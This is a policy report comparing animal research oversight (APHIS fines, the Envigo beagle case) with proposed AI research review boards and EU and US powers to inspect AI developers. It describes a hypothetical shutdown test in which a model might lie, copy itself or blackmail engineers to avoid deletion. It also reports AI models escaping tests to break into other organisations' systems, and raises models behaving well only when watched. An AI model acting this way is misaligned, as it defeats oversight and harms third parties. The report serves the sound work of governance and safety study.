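The same audit shows how the worksheet APHIS used to calculate settlement offers could reduce a maximum fine of $10,000 to $39. In the audit's example, a small dealer commits a minor violation that does not affect any animal's health. APHIS takes off $5,000 for the size of the business, $3,000 for a clean record and $1,700 because the violation was not grave, which leaves $300. A 25 per cent discount for good faith brings the fine to $225. APHIS then takes off 75 per cent to persuade the dealer to settle, and can take off another 30 per cent of what remains at its discretion.

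The discount for size was slightly smaller for research facilities, so the same steps would have left a laboratory paying about $131.

Real cases were more serious than this example, but the discounts were still large. The auditors examined 30 settlements from 2012, most of them for violations that had endangered or killed animals. The fines averaged 86 per cent below the legal maximum. Congress had raised that maximum from $3,750 to $10,000 in 2008 to make fines tougher, but APHIS largely cancelled the increase in February 2012 by raising its settlement discount from 50 to 75 per cent.

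APHIS replied that the department's own judges were imposing lower fines than it asked for, so asking for high fines was risky. The auditors checked 94 of the judges' decisions and found only four in which the fine was below what APHIS would have accepted in a settlement. In 71 of the cases, the judges had suspended, revoked or denied a licence or disqualified the violator, often in addition to a fine. Research facilities need no licence under the Act and so have none to lose, which makes small fines a bigger weakness in enforcement against them than against dealers.

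Some discounts are harder to judge. A technician at a research facility in Missouri left a chinchilla in a cage that went through an industrial washer, and water of at least 180 degrees Fahrenheit killed it. APHIS reduced the fine from $4,000 to $3,000 for good faith because the facility had reported the death itself and changed its procedures. The auditors objected that facilities should not get a good-faith discount when an animal has suffered and died. But facilities have less reason to report deaths if they expect no credit for it, and inspectors who visit once a year will not see most accidents.

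APHIS also dropped cases. By 2011 its investigators had a backlog of more than 2,000 cases across all the agency's programmes, and a single investigation often took about 20 months. Managers asked the animal care unit to close 646 cases. It closed 392, of which 211 ended with a warning letter and 181 with no action. At least 59 of the closures broke the unit's own criteria, because the cases involved grave harm or repeat violations. At a laboratory in Oregon, staff had found two rabbits with broken legs and decided to put one down, but killed a healthy rabbit by mistake. An airline with 22 open cases, in which 13 animals had died, received one warning letter. APHIS later reported that it had cut its open cases by 80 per cent and the average investigation from 632 days to 328, but part of that reduction came from abandoning investigations.

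The auditors had been making similar criticisms since 1995, when they found that some violators treated fines as a cost of doing business. They made the same point about research facilities in 2005. National Geographic's *Toothless and ‘paltry’* describes a later example at Colorado State University, which paid a $5,800 fine for violations that included animal deaths. The university had received $6.7 million from the NIH for a new bat research facility, more than a thousand times the fine. It had reported the deaths of 20 bats itself and said it had fixed the problem before the department acted.

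Recent audits have focused on dog breeders. In 2021 the auditors concluded that the department "is not able to ensure the overall health and humane treatment of animals", according to Vermont Law School, although the pandemic had limited the scope of their work. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) found that APHIS did not consistently document violations or impose meaningful penalties, partly because it was short of staff.

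### The Envigo beagles

The best-known recent failure involved Envigo, a breeder that kept thousands of beagles in Cumberland County, Virginia, and sold them for medical and scientific research. USDA inspectors who visited in July 2021 learned from the company's own records that more than 300 puppies had died of unknown causes in about seven months. They found more serious violations on several return visits and had issued more than 60 citations by May 2022.

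The inspections therefore worked, in the sense that officials knew what was happening to the dogs. The department could also have suspended Envigo's dealer licence but did not, and the company went on breeding dogs for ten months after the July inspection.

The Justice Department stopped the breeding. In May 2022, federal agents searched Envigo's site under a warrant, the department sued the company, and a federal judge issued an emergency order restricting its operations. Envigo then surrendered more than 4,000 beagles for adoption.

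PETA's *Guilty! Envigo Convicted, Fined $22 Million in Historic Plea Agreement* (2024) attributes the citations and the search warrant to the group's undercover investigation at the site. This is a campaign group's account of its own success, but an employee who is there every day can see things that an inspector visiting for a day or two cannot, and an undercover worker does not depend on the government to publish her findings.

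The criminal case took two more years. On 3 June 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Envigo RMS, LLC, et al*, one Envigo company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act and another to conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act. dvm360 (2024) reported that the water pollution charge was a felony but the animal welfare charge was only a misdemeanour. The court later imposed probation and a total of $22 million in criminal fines for the two offences. The U.S. Department of Justice called the fine the largest ever in an Animal Welfare Act case. Envigo's parent company, Inotiv, guaranteed more than $35 million in total payments and accepted a compliance monitor and higher standards of care.

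Separate agencies held the powers to find violations and to stop them. The inspectors could document dying puppies but could not shut the kennels, and their superiors, who could have suspended the licence, did not. The prosecutors and the court could end the breeding, but they had no inspectors of their own making regular visits and relied on others for evidence.

The Envigo outcome is also a poor guide to what would happen at a laboratory, because the criminal clause prosecutors used does not cover research facilities.

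### When the records disappeared

Publicity can hurt an institution more than a fine of a few thousand dollars, but it depends on public access to the inspectors' reports. In February 2017, APHIS removed its database of inspection reports and enforcement records from its website, citing privacy. It restored some reports on research facilities within weeks, but anyone who wanted the rest had to file a freedom of information request and wait.

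Animal protection groups sued, and in December 2019 Congress used a spending law to order the department to republish the records. APHIS restored the database in early 2020. Journalists and campaigners could again read such reports online by the time inspectors found the dead puppies at Envigo.

Those three years are not a clean test of whether publicity makes laboratories behave better, because the obvious measure, the number of citations, also depends on how many inspectors there are and what they choose to write down. But the episode showed that an agency could withdraw public access on its own, and that fully restoring it took an act of Congress.

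### Fewer inspectors and smaller fines

Each inspector now has far more facilities to cover. A 2014 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General found that APHIS had 125 inspectors for 8,656 licensed or registered facilities in fiscal 2010, or about 69 each. By March 2025 there were roughly 152 facilities for each inspector or supervisor. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* reports that the agency lost about 15 per cent of its inspectors in the first few months of 2025. Faunalytics does research for animal advocates, but its count of facilities is close to the official one.

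Inspections have increased too, from 7,670 in 2021 to around 9,700 in 2024, but more slowly than the number of facilities. The law requires laboratories to be inspected every year, so the shortage is more likely to shorten their inspections than to reduce how many they get. In the 2014 audit, inspectors who had skipped protocols already blamed a lack of time.

Fines were already low and have fallen further. News From The States reports that APHIS reached 15 settlements worth $220,000 in 2023, and that administrative orders in 19 cases imposed another $35,000. The article describes everyone involved as a breeder, but it counts more than 16,000 licence holders, which suggests that the figures cover all the businesses and institutions APHIS regulates. By fiscal 2025, the yearly total from administrative orders had fallen to $5,500.

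Courthouse News reported on a study that attributes the fall in fines to *Jarkesy*, the 2024 ruling on agencies' in-house judges. The timing fits, and the ruling could reduce settlements as well as orders. Laboratories accept discounted fines to avoid a hearing, and they have less reason to pay if they think a court would throw out the hearing's result. But *Jarkesy* cannot explain the weak penalties that auditors found between 1995 and 2014. APHIS was also losing inspectors while fines fell. Prosecutors can still go to federal court, as they did with Envigo, but they are unlikely to do so often for violations that carry such small fines.

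## What has been proposed for AI on the model of animal research, and does the comparison hold?

Most AI proposals modelled on animal research oversight adopt its review committees but not its inspections. Outsiders would read a research plan before the work began, but few of the proposals specify who would visit the laboratory afterwards or what would happen to a developer that ignored the committee.

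### Committees to review AI research

John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel make the simplest proposal, which is for mixed committees. *Here's why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (The Next Web, 2019) describes committees that would weigh the ethical risks of new AI designs against the benefits. The committees would judge whether research is permissible, which sounds like prior approval, but Basl and Schwitzgebel do not say whether a refusal would bind anyone. They propose no inspections or punishments, so an inspectorate would extend their idea.

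They argue mainly that the committees should exist before any AI is harmed. Protections for human and animal subjects came only after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers watched syphilis progress in Black men for 40 years without treating them. In Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, Basl describes a "nightmare scenario" in which people build a machine mind and hurt it without knowing it.

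*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes a committee in much more detail, intended mainly to protect people. It would combine features of the boards that review research on human subjects, animal care committees, and the biosafety committees that review work with engineered DNA. Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including AI programmers and a community member with no tie to the institution. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak for them, much as a veterinarian speaks for the animals on an animal care committee, and an AI might eventually take that seat.

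The biosafety committee is Jordan's main model, because it deals with the most uncertain science. She sorts AI into four risk groups, from games that predict how a player will perform to superintelligent systems that copy themselves beyond human control. For the lowest-risk work, researchers would only have to notify the committee. They would need its approval for the next group, and the riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee. Jordan's precedent for the federal committee was a national NIH committee that had held public hearings on the most worrying genetic projects, but in April 2019, six months before she published, the NIH turned it into a forum for broader discussion of new technologies.

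The risk groups are also outdated. Jordan puts autocorrect and diagnostic software for doctors in the same low-risk group, but a single language model can now do both jobs and break into computers. Her scheme also exempts anyone who buys a commercial AI system to study it, so it would exempt much of the testing that outsiders now do on the most capable public models.

Jordan asks for research to be approved in advance and warns that researchers may defy a committee without authority to investigate or enforce. But she does not design an inspectorate, and she leaves open when an official could face a fine or prison for approving harmful research. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) notes that earlier proposals for review bodies, including an AI research review committee, were made without observing any in practice.

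AI safety researchers have also discussed a lighter board that would adapt the rules for research on people. It could be a regulator, an outside consultancy or a team inside the developer, and it might only give advice. It would consider whether to ask for a model's consent, when researchers may deceive the model, whether to tell it the truth afterwards, and how to watch for distress during the experiment. A small program could monitor the model's outputs or internal activity and alert a person when some measure of distress gets too high. Without such monitoring, researchers might not learn that an experiment had gone badly until they read the transcripts, after thousands of runs.

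Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, offers ethics committees a way to decide how much protection a system should get. If it shows no sign of inner experience, researchers can treat it as equipment. If it shows distress or expresses preferences, it gets some moral consideration, and if researchers strongly presume that it is conscious, it gets full consideration. The scheme is guidance for review before an experiment begins, and it relies on the researchers to notice these signs, keep checking for new ones during the experiment, and suspend the work if any appear.

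### Licences, principles and penalties

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes requiring a licence for companies that are trying to build an AI that may be sentient (capable of experiences that feel good or bad), or whose work carries even a small risk of producing one. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to an enforceable code of practice and, if necessary, help pay to create it.

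Birch tentatively suggests that the code should make companies justify their work to an independent panel and disclose the number and type of possibly sentient systems they are making. They would also have to publish at once any behaviour that scientists treat as a sign of sentience in animals. His model is animal research in Britain, where it is illegal to experiment on sentient animals wholly in secret, but panel members must keep what they learn confidential. His proposal requires prior approval and implies a punishment, since an authority that grants licences can presumably withdraw them. He does not describe inspectors for AI, although the British system has them.

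The hard part is deciding who needs a licence. Rules that cover only the research singled out by current theories of consciousness will include some very simple programs but miss the large language models that people argue about. Adding language models will extend the rules to nearly the whole industry. Thomas Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial experience has the same difficulty. Birch would accept the wider coverage for a licensing scheme, because signing up to a code is much less of a burden on a company than stopping work.

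Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, rely on organisations to restrain themselves. Under their principles, a company could build a possibly conscious system only if doing so would significantly help to prevent mistreatment or understand the risks, and only if it took measures to minimise suffering. The company would move gradually and consult outsiders before going further. Independent experts would audit how it assesses its systems for consciousness, and one auditor might serve several competitors to avoid depending on any one of them. Conscium, the London company where Lappas works, funded Butlin's research. Even so, Butlin and Lappas admit that voluntary measures may fail against strong incentives, and they think legislation will probably be necessary.

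They also say that a team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally withhold the full technical details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. The team could still meet Birch's demand for immediate publication by reporting what the system did but not how to build it. But a company could cite the welfare of its AI to keep out competitors and critics, so someone independent would have to see the details.

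*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026) comes closest to describing a full system of enforcement. It surveys ways to discourage companies from creating "digital minds", AI systems that matter morally for their own sake. Developers would have to submit each new model for tests, and a model that showed enough signs of moral status would need further tests or a licence. To get the licence, the developer might have to promise to preserve the model's weights and interview it about its welfare. Outside evaluators could judge whether a developer had mistreated a system, and the penalty would rise with the severity of the mistreatment and the probability that the system matters morally.

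These are options for study, and the essay concedes that none has political support yet. Most would take effect when a developer deploys or releases a model, so they might not cover an experiment on a model kept inside the laboratory. The essay calls for institutions to monitor compliance but does not propose a right of entry for them. Staffing them would also be difficult. According to *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, probably fewer than ten full-time digital minds researchers worldwide pay close attention to governance.

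### Can an AI be harmed?

The law already protects rabbits, so a government inspector at Marlow State does not have to decide whether a rabbit can suffer. No comparable law lists the AI systems that deserve protection, and philosophers disagree about whether any do.

Gary Comstock, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, thinks current AI systems do not need a review board to protect them. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in July 2026, he compares Anthropic's model Claude with "far-persons", his term for animals such as dogs and pigs. These animals have a unified point of view, and they remember and anticipate over short spans. They also use concepts, work out what causes what, and feel pleasure, pain and basic emotions. Comstock thinks Claude has all these traits except the feelings, and he concludes that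 it therefore cannot be harmed.

Comstock's reason is that feelings, as far as anyone knows, are chemical in origin and help a living body survive. He considers the objection that evolution has produced eyes by several routes and from different materials, so it might produce feeling by more than one route too. He replies that an eye gathers information about the outside world, which silicon can also do, whereas pain signals the state of a body that can be injured, and Claude has no such body. He calls his view a "considered hunch" and accepts that the question is open. Lori Marino is less cautious. The title of her 2026 reply to Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) states that AI can never be sentient.

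If Comstock is right, a welfare board would delay safety tests without benefiting anyone. He accepts that if he is wrong, AI systems could be harmed and people could protect them. But he expects a sentient AI to be as far above humans as many people think humans are above chimpanzees, and he points out that review boards exist to protect the vulnerable from the powerful. He suggests that the AI might then need to seek a board's approval before experimenting on humans. This last step is weak because researchers who can edit, restart or delete a model have power over it however intelligent it is, and intelligence would not make its pain less severe.

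Birch would act before philosophers settle the matter. He classes a system as a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, and considers it negligent to ignore precautions for a candidate. In his 2024 book he judged that no AI was yet a candidate but that large language models were an investigation priority. That judgment would justify funding research and taking easy precautions now, but it gives a committee little ground for refusing an experiment.

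### What would count as distress?

The reviewers in Plous and Herzog's study agreed only about the animals' pain, for which they had detailed criteria. An AI committee would have no such criteria, so its decisions would probably be even less consistent.

For *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers subjected a model to harsh criticism and belittling language to see what it would give up to avoid them. They found no established standard for how unpleasant an experiment on an AI may be, so they had to choose a level themselves, using pilot tests. They decided to go ahead because the results might protect many future systems. That may well have been the right decision, but they were judging their own experiment.

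Asking a language model whether it is suffering is of limited help. Birch describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, although it only converts pressure into an expression. Language models are a harder case because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can describe misery convincingly whether or not they feel any. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and argues that it leaves people with worse evidence about a talking AI than about a fish. A fish's behaviour is harder to explain away because the fish does not know what humans find persuasive.

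Birch would rather look inside the model for the kinds of processing considered important in theories of consciousness, although researchers cannot yet do this reliably. Companies could game that evidence too. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* describes a hypothetical law that protects any AI with a certain internal structure from arbitrary deletion. A company that wanted to keep deleting its models could remove the structure and preserve their abilities. It could also fund research that favoured whichever signs were easiest to avoid. A laboratory cannot redesign its rabbits to take them outside the Animal Welfare Act, although it can switch to rats bred for research, which the Act does not cover.

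### Consent, copies and deception

Research on people normally requires their consent, and Wolfson shows why this is hard to apply to AI. An experiment to find out whether a system is conscious may hurt it, so it should agree first. But nobody can tell whether its agreement means anything without knowing what kind of mind it has, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Behavior that looks like refusal doesn't settle the question, since a thermostat also "refuses" to turn on the heating in a warm room. Animal research avoids this problem because a committee decides for the animals instead of seeking their consent. In this respect, the rules for animal research suit AI better than those for human research, as long as the committee does not treat an AI system's compliance as consent.

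Neither model was designed for subjects that can be copied. An inspector at Marlow State can count 20 rabbits and compare the number with the university's records. If Larkspur runs one AI model 3,000 times, an inspector there might count one subject, 3,000 subjects or none. Butlin and Lappas leave open how to count AI systems at risk of suffering, and whether destroying one is morally like killing an animal. Inspectors could count runs, because a computer can record each one, but that would not tell them how many individuals took part.

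Larkspur can also stop a run and keep the model's weights, whereas Marlow State's surgeons may have to kill a rabbit to end its pain. A rule to stop early is therefore much less burdensome for AI research than for animal research.

Deceiving an AI seems closer to deceiving a person than to anything scientists do to rabbits. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers and tell them the truth afterwards. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that its researchers, who manipulated models' internal activity to study pain, used the lowest effective intensity and the fewest test items that would give adequate statistics. But they did not debrief the models, reasoning that this would expose new copies to the same upsetting material for an uncertain benefit. Comstock had a similar difficulty when he lost Claude's answer to a question about its mental states. He asked for it again in a later session, and Claude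 had no memory of giving it.

Much of this research no longer has a human experimenter at every step. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes auditing tools in which one model questions another in hostile scenarios, and automated researchers that propose training methods and evaluate the results. An animal care committee approves a plan that a scientist wrote in advance. If the experimenting model generates each scenario during the experiment, a committee can only approve limits on what the model may do and how many times, and check the records afterward.

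### A shutdown test under review

In an invented example, Larkspur's researchers want to know whether a new model would sabotage the company to avoid being shut down. They propose 10,000 runs in which the model is given an office assistant's job and forged emails saying that engineers will delete it at five o'clock. They will record whether it lies, tries to copy itself or blackmails an engineer.

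*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) outlines one experiment that trains a model under threat of shutdown or punishment, and another that uses fabricated messages to press a model to abandon what it has learned. The paper recommends using only as much pressure as the result requires. It also recommends outside review, because the investigators, who want their hypothesis to succeed, would otherwise decide how much pressure is required.

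Larkspur's committee first asks whether the researchers need to deceive the model. They could ask the model what it would do, but its answer might not match its behavior. If they told it about the test, it might behave well only because it was being watched. The committee accepts the deception but tells the researchers to test the emails on an older, simpler model first.

The committee then asks why the researchers need 10,000 runs. If the model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. About 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, and about 3,000 give the same chance for behaviour that occurs once in a thousand. The researchers say that once in a thousand would be alarming in a model that will carry out millions of tasks. They agree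 to start with 300 runs, continue to 3,000 only if they see nothing, and come back to the committee if they want more.

Next the committee tries to make the test less unpleasant. It removes insults that don't affect the result and ends each run as soon as the model has made its choice. A final message will tell the model that nobody is going to delete it. This avoids reopening old conversations, though it may do little good when the conversation ends a moment later. The committee also deletes an email that promises to preserve the model if it confesses, because Larkspur does not intend to keep the promise. Later models might learn about the trick and distrust a genuine offer.

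An American animal care committee could approve the plan at this point, but a British-style review must also weigh the harm against the benefit. One member of the review panel agrees with Comstock and puts the harm at zero. Another thinks there is a small chance that the model suffers in every run. Both vote for the test because 3,000 short runs could reveal a danger to a great many people. They would be more likely to disagree about a plan to threaten a model during weeks of training to see whether fear improved its behaviour.

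The committee has made the experiment smaller and probably milder without having to decide whether the model can suffer. But it has seen only a plan, and Larkspur might still carry out 30,000 runs. An inspector could check the number of runs in the logs, if Larkspur had kept them and she had a right to read them. An AI laboratory could be easier to inspect than an animal one in this respect, because a complete transcript shows exactly what the researchers told the model, even months later. An inspector who arrives after the rabbits are dead has only the notes that staff chose to make.

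### When the possible victim is outside the laboratory

The welfare committee's changes would do little to protect the public. Kinder emails would not stop a model from getting onto the internet, and with fewer runs, researchers could miss a rare but dangerous behaviour. A safety reviewer would ask what the model could reach if it tried to escape, who would notice, and how quickly they could cut it off.

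Several features of animal oversight would still be useful. The rules could require Larkspur to submit a written plan before the test and get approval for significant changes. A committee could suspend the work after a technician complained, and the law could protect the technician from retaliation. The case for an outside member also applies to AI, because the people whose computers a model might attack, like the rabbits, have no say in whether the experiment goes ahead.

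The three Rs of animal research (replace animals where possible, reduce their number and refine the procedures) apply only partly to AI. Testing a weaker model first could protect the public as well as the model. Reducing the number of runs could protect the public if each run carries a risk of escape, but not if the extra runs are needed to find out how the model behaves. Containment matters more for safety, so Jordan's use of biosafety committees is more helpful here than her borrowing from animal care. Biosafety rules match the review and the physical precautions to the damage an organism could do if it escaped.

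An AI safety inspector would also have to look outside the laboratory. An animal research inspector can examine the rabbits for injuries in the building where they are kept. In a break-in like those by Anthropic's models, the damage is on other organisations' computers, and the victims may not notice it. The safety inspector would therefore need network records and reports from possible victims as well as access to the laboratory.

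A local committee is also a poor judge of a risk that falls mostly on strangers. Its members may work for Larkspur or live nearby, while the company whose systems the model attacks could be in another country. Jordan's federal committee would help, because the institution would no longer decide on the most dangerous projects. But it would not settle what to do if safety reviewers wanted 10,000 runs and the welfare committee would allow only 3,000. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* suggests that companies write guidelines for ranking AI welfare against their other aims, which would leave that decision to the developer.

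## What powers do public authorities already have to inspect AI developers?

Since 2 August 2026, European Union officials have been able to demand an AI developer's documents, test its models with access to their internals, and fine it. No authority in the United States or Britain has a legal right to routinely inspect how a laboratory develops its models, although the US government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw its models.

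Police can search a laboratory if they persuade a judge that it holds evidence of a crime. An inspectorate needs powers it can use before anyone has such evidence. The powers that matter are demanding documents, testing the model, entering the premises, questioning staff, stopping the work and imposing fines.

### Testing models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable models must also address "systemic risks", which include cyber offences and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these duties through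 its AI Office.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as an escalating sequence. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer whose test machine was online for six hours in May, sells its models in Europe and the AI Office hears about the lapse.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask for the documents Larkspur must draw up and anything else it needs to judge whether Larkspur has complied, which could include the network logs for April as well as May. Larkspur's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Larkspur is responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

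If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The article mentions access through APIs (the connections that let outside software query a model), "further appropriate technical means" and source code. A developer could have disputed for years whether that wording covered deeper access.

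The Commission settled most of the argument on 20 July 2026, when it adopted detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A draft dated 12 March had already extended access to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Uuk (2026) welcomed that list in April in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The adopted text keeps every item and also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise Larkspur could find out which tests the evaluators were running and adjust the model to pass them.

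Uuk wanted the rules to guarantee access to versions of a model from before the developer adds safety measures, because those measures can hide what the model can do. The adopted text does not mention these versions, but if Larkspur's staff use one, the employee standard probably covers it. The Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposed duty to publish a summary of each evaluation.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures once it has a prima facie case, including keeping a model off the market. These powers mostly concern what reaches the market. If Larkspur were using a dangerous model only on its own premises, the Commission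 would have to argue that stopping a training run or an experiment counts as reducing the risk, and nobody has tested that argument.

The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay €600 million. The same ceiling applies to breaking the rules, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers and ignoring a requested measure. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but the article contains no such tier.)

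Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, including the right to a hearing before an adverse decision. The implementing regulation gives them at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and limits the answer to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. It can ask for documents or test a model without opening formal proceedings, so those proceedings are mainly a step towards a fine.

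None of these articles lets officials enter Larkspur's offices or interview the engineer who ran the May test. Officials would have to rely on Larkspur's written account of what she did and whatever they could find in its records and its model.

### The EU's right of entry

The AI Office can enter premises under a different part of the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added *Article 75a* through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms for the length of the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive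 competence*.

Some national laws require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary. A company that refuses an inspection the office has formally ordered faces daily penalties, which *Article 75c* caps at 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

However, officials can use the right of entry only to check AI systems, meaning the products people use, and not the models inside them. It covers products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Officials could visit Larkspur's Paris office if they suspected its chatbot broke the rules, but they could not use this power just to find out how Larkspur had tested the underlying model.

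This line will be hard to maintain because the chatbot and the model may share engineers and servers. Under Article 75a, officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. Using evidence about the model found during a chatbot inspection might fit within that wording, though a court could disagree.

The more serious limit is that EU officials have no right of entry in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Location matters less for the Commission's power to test models, since a developer can provide remote access to weights and servers.

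### Does the research exemption protect internal testing?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The break-ins of summer 2026 all happened during tests. If the exemptions cover those tests, the AI Office has strong powers over released models but very little power over the internal use where those incidents began.

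*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, in Punto Informatico, quotes a Commission official who offered a way around this problem. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading would cover the worst cases, but it would make the law depend on luck, because a developer with very poor containment would have broken no rule until its model happened to escape. If Larkspur's model did nothing with its connection in May, the lapse would fall outside the Act under this reading.

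A better argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the poor assessment is the violation, whether or not anything escapes. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, so a developer can still argue that its system doesn't meet that definition.

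The exemption is weakest for models on sale, but by OpenAI's account most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an unreleased research model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. The preamble partly supports her argument. It treats a developer's own model as exempt when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that writes much of the code for a commercial one might not qualify. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot create duties that the law's articles leave out.

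The Act might also apply because Article 2's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that attacks a real company is certainly acting in real-world conditions. Larkspur would reply that this phrase refers to planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and that it planned none. That reply seems fairly strong on the wording, although accepting it would reward a company for not knowing where its model was.

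### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, officials said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Commission later judged the information they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

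KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the two developers' replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, and which violations it would allege has not been made public.

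The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before August 2026, when its power to fine under Article 101 took effect. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission could respond by pursuing failures that continued into August 2026, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate. The case also faces political pressure, since President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

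### What the US government can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, is the federal body with the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot require developers to submit to testing. It tests models for security risks under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A developer would break no law by declining to sign or by withholding a model.

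In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

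Animal research inspectors can look at an experiment but cannot stop it, whereas in this episode the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from offering a model, though no statute let it inspect how the company had developed it. Since the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what a developer must do to avoid the same treatment, or whether officials apply the same test to every company.

Export law is powerful because it defines exports broadly. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A strict control on a model could therefore bar some of the developer's own staff, as well as its customers abroad, from using it. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company in writing that a particular activity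 needs a licence, without first making rules for the whole industry. Software published without restrictions is generally exempt, so export controls would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the Commerce Department demand records, subpoena witnesses and impose heavy penalties. The department can use these powers only to enforce export rules. It could not use them to investigate whether Larkspur kept its safety promises unless someone found a way to make those promises a condition of an export licence.

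The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, comes closer to granting the power to inspect. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and its text also covers inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Act in an executive order requiring developers to report on the training of powerful models, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

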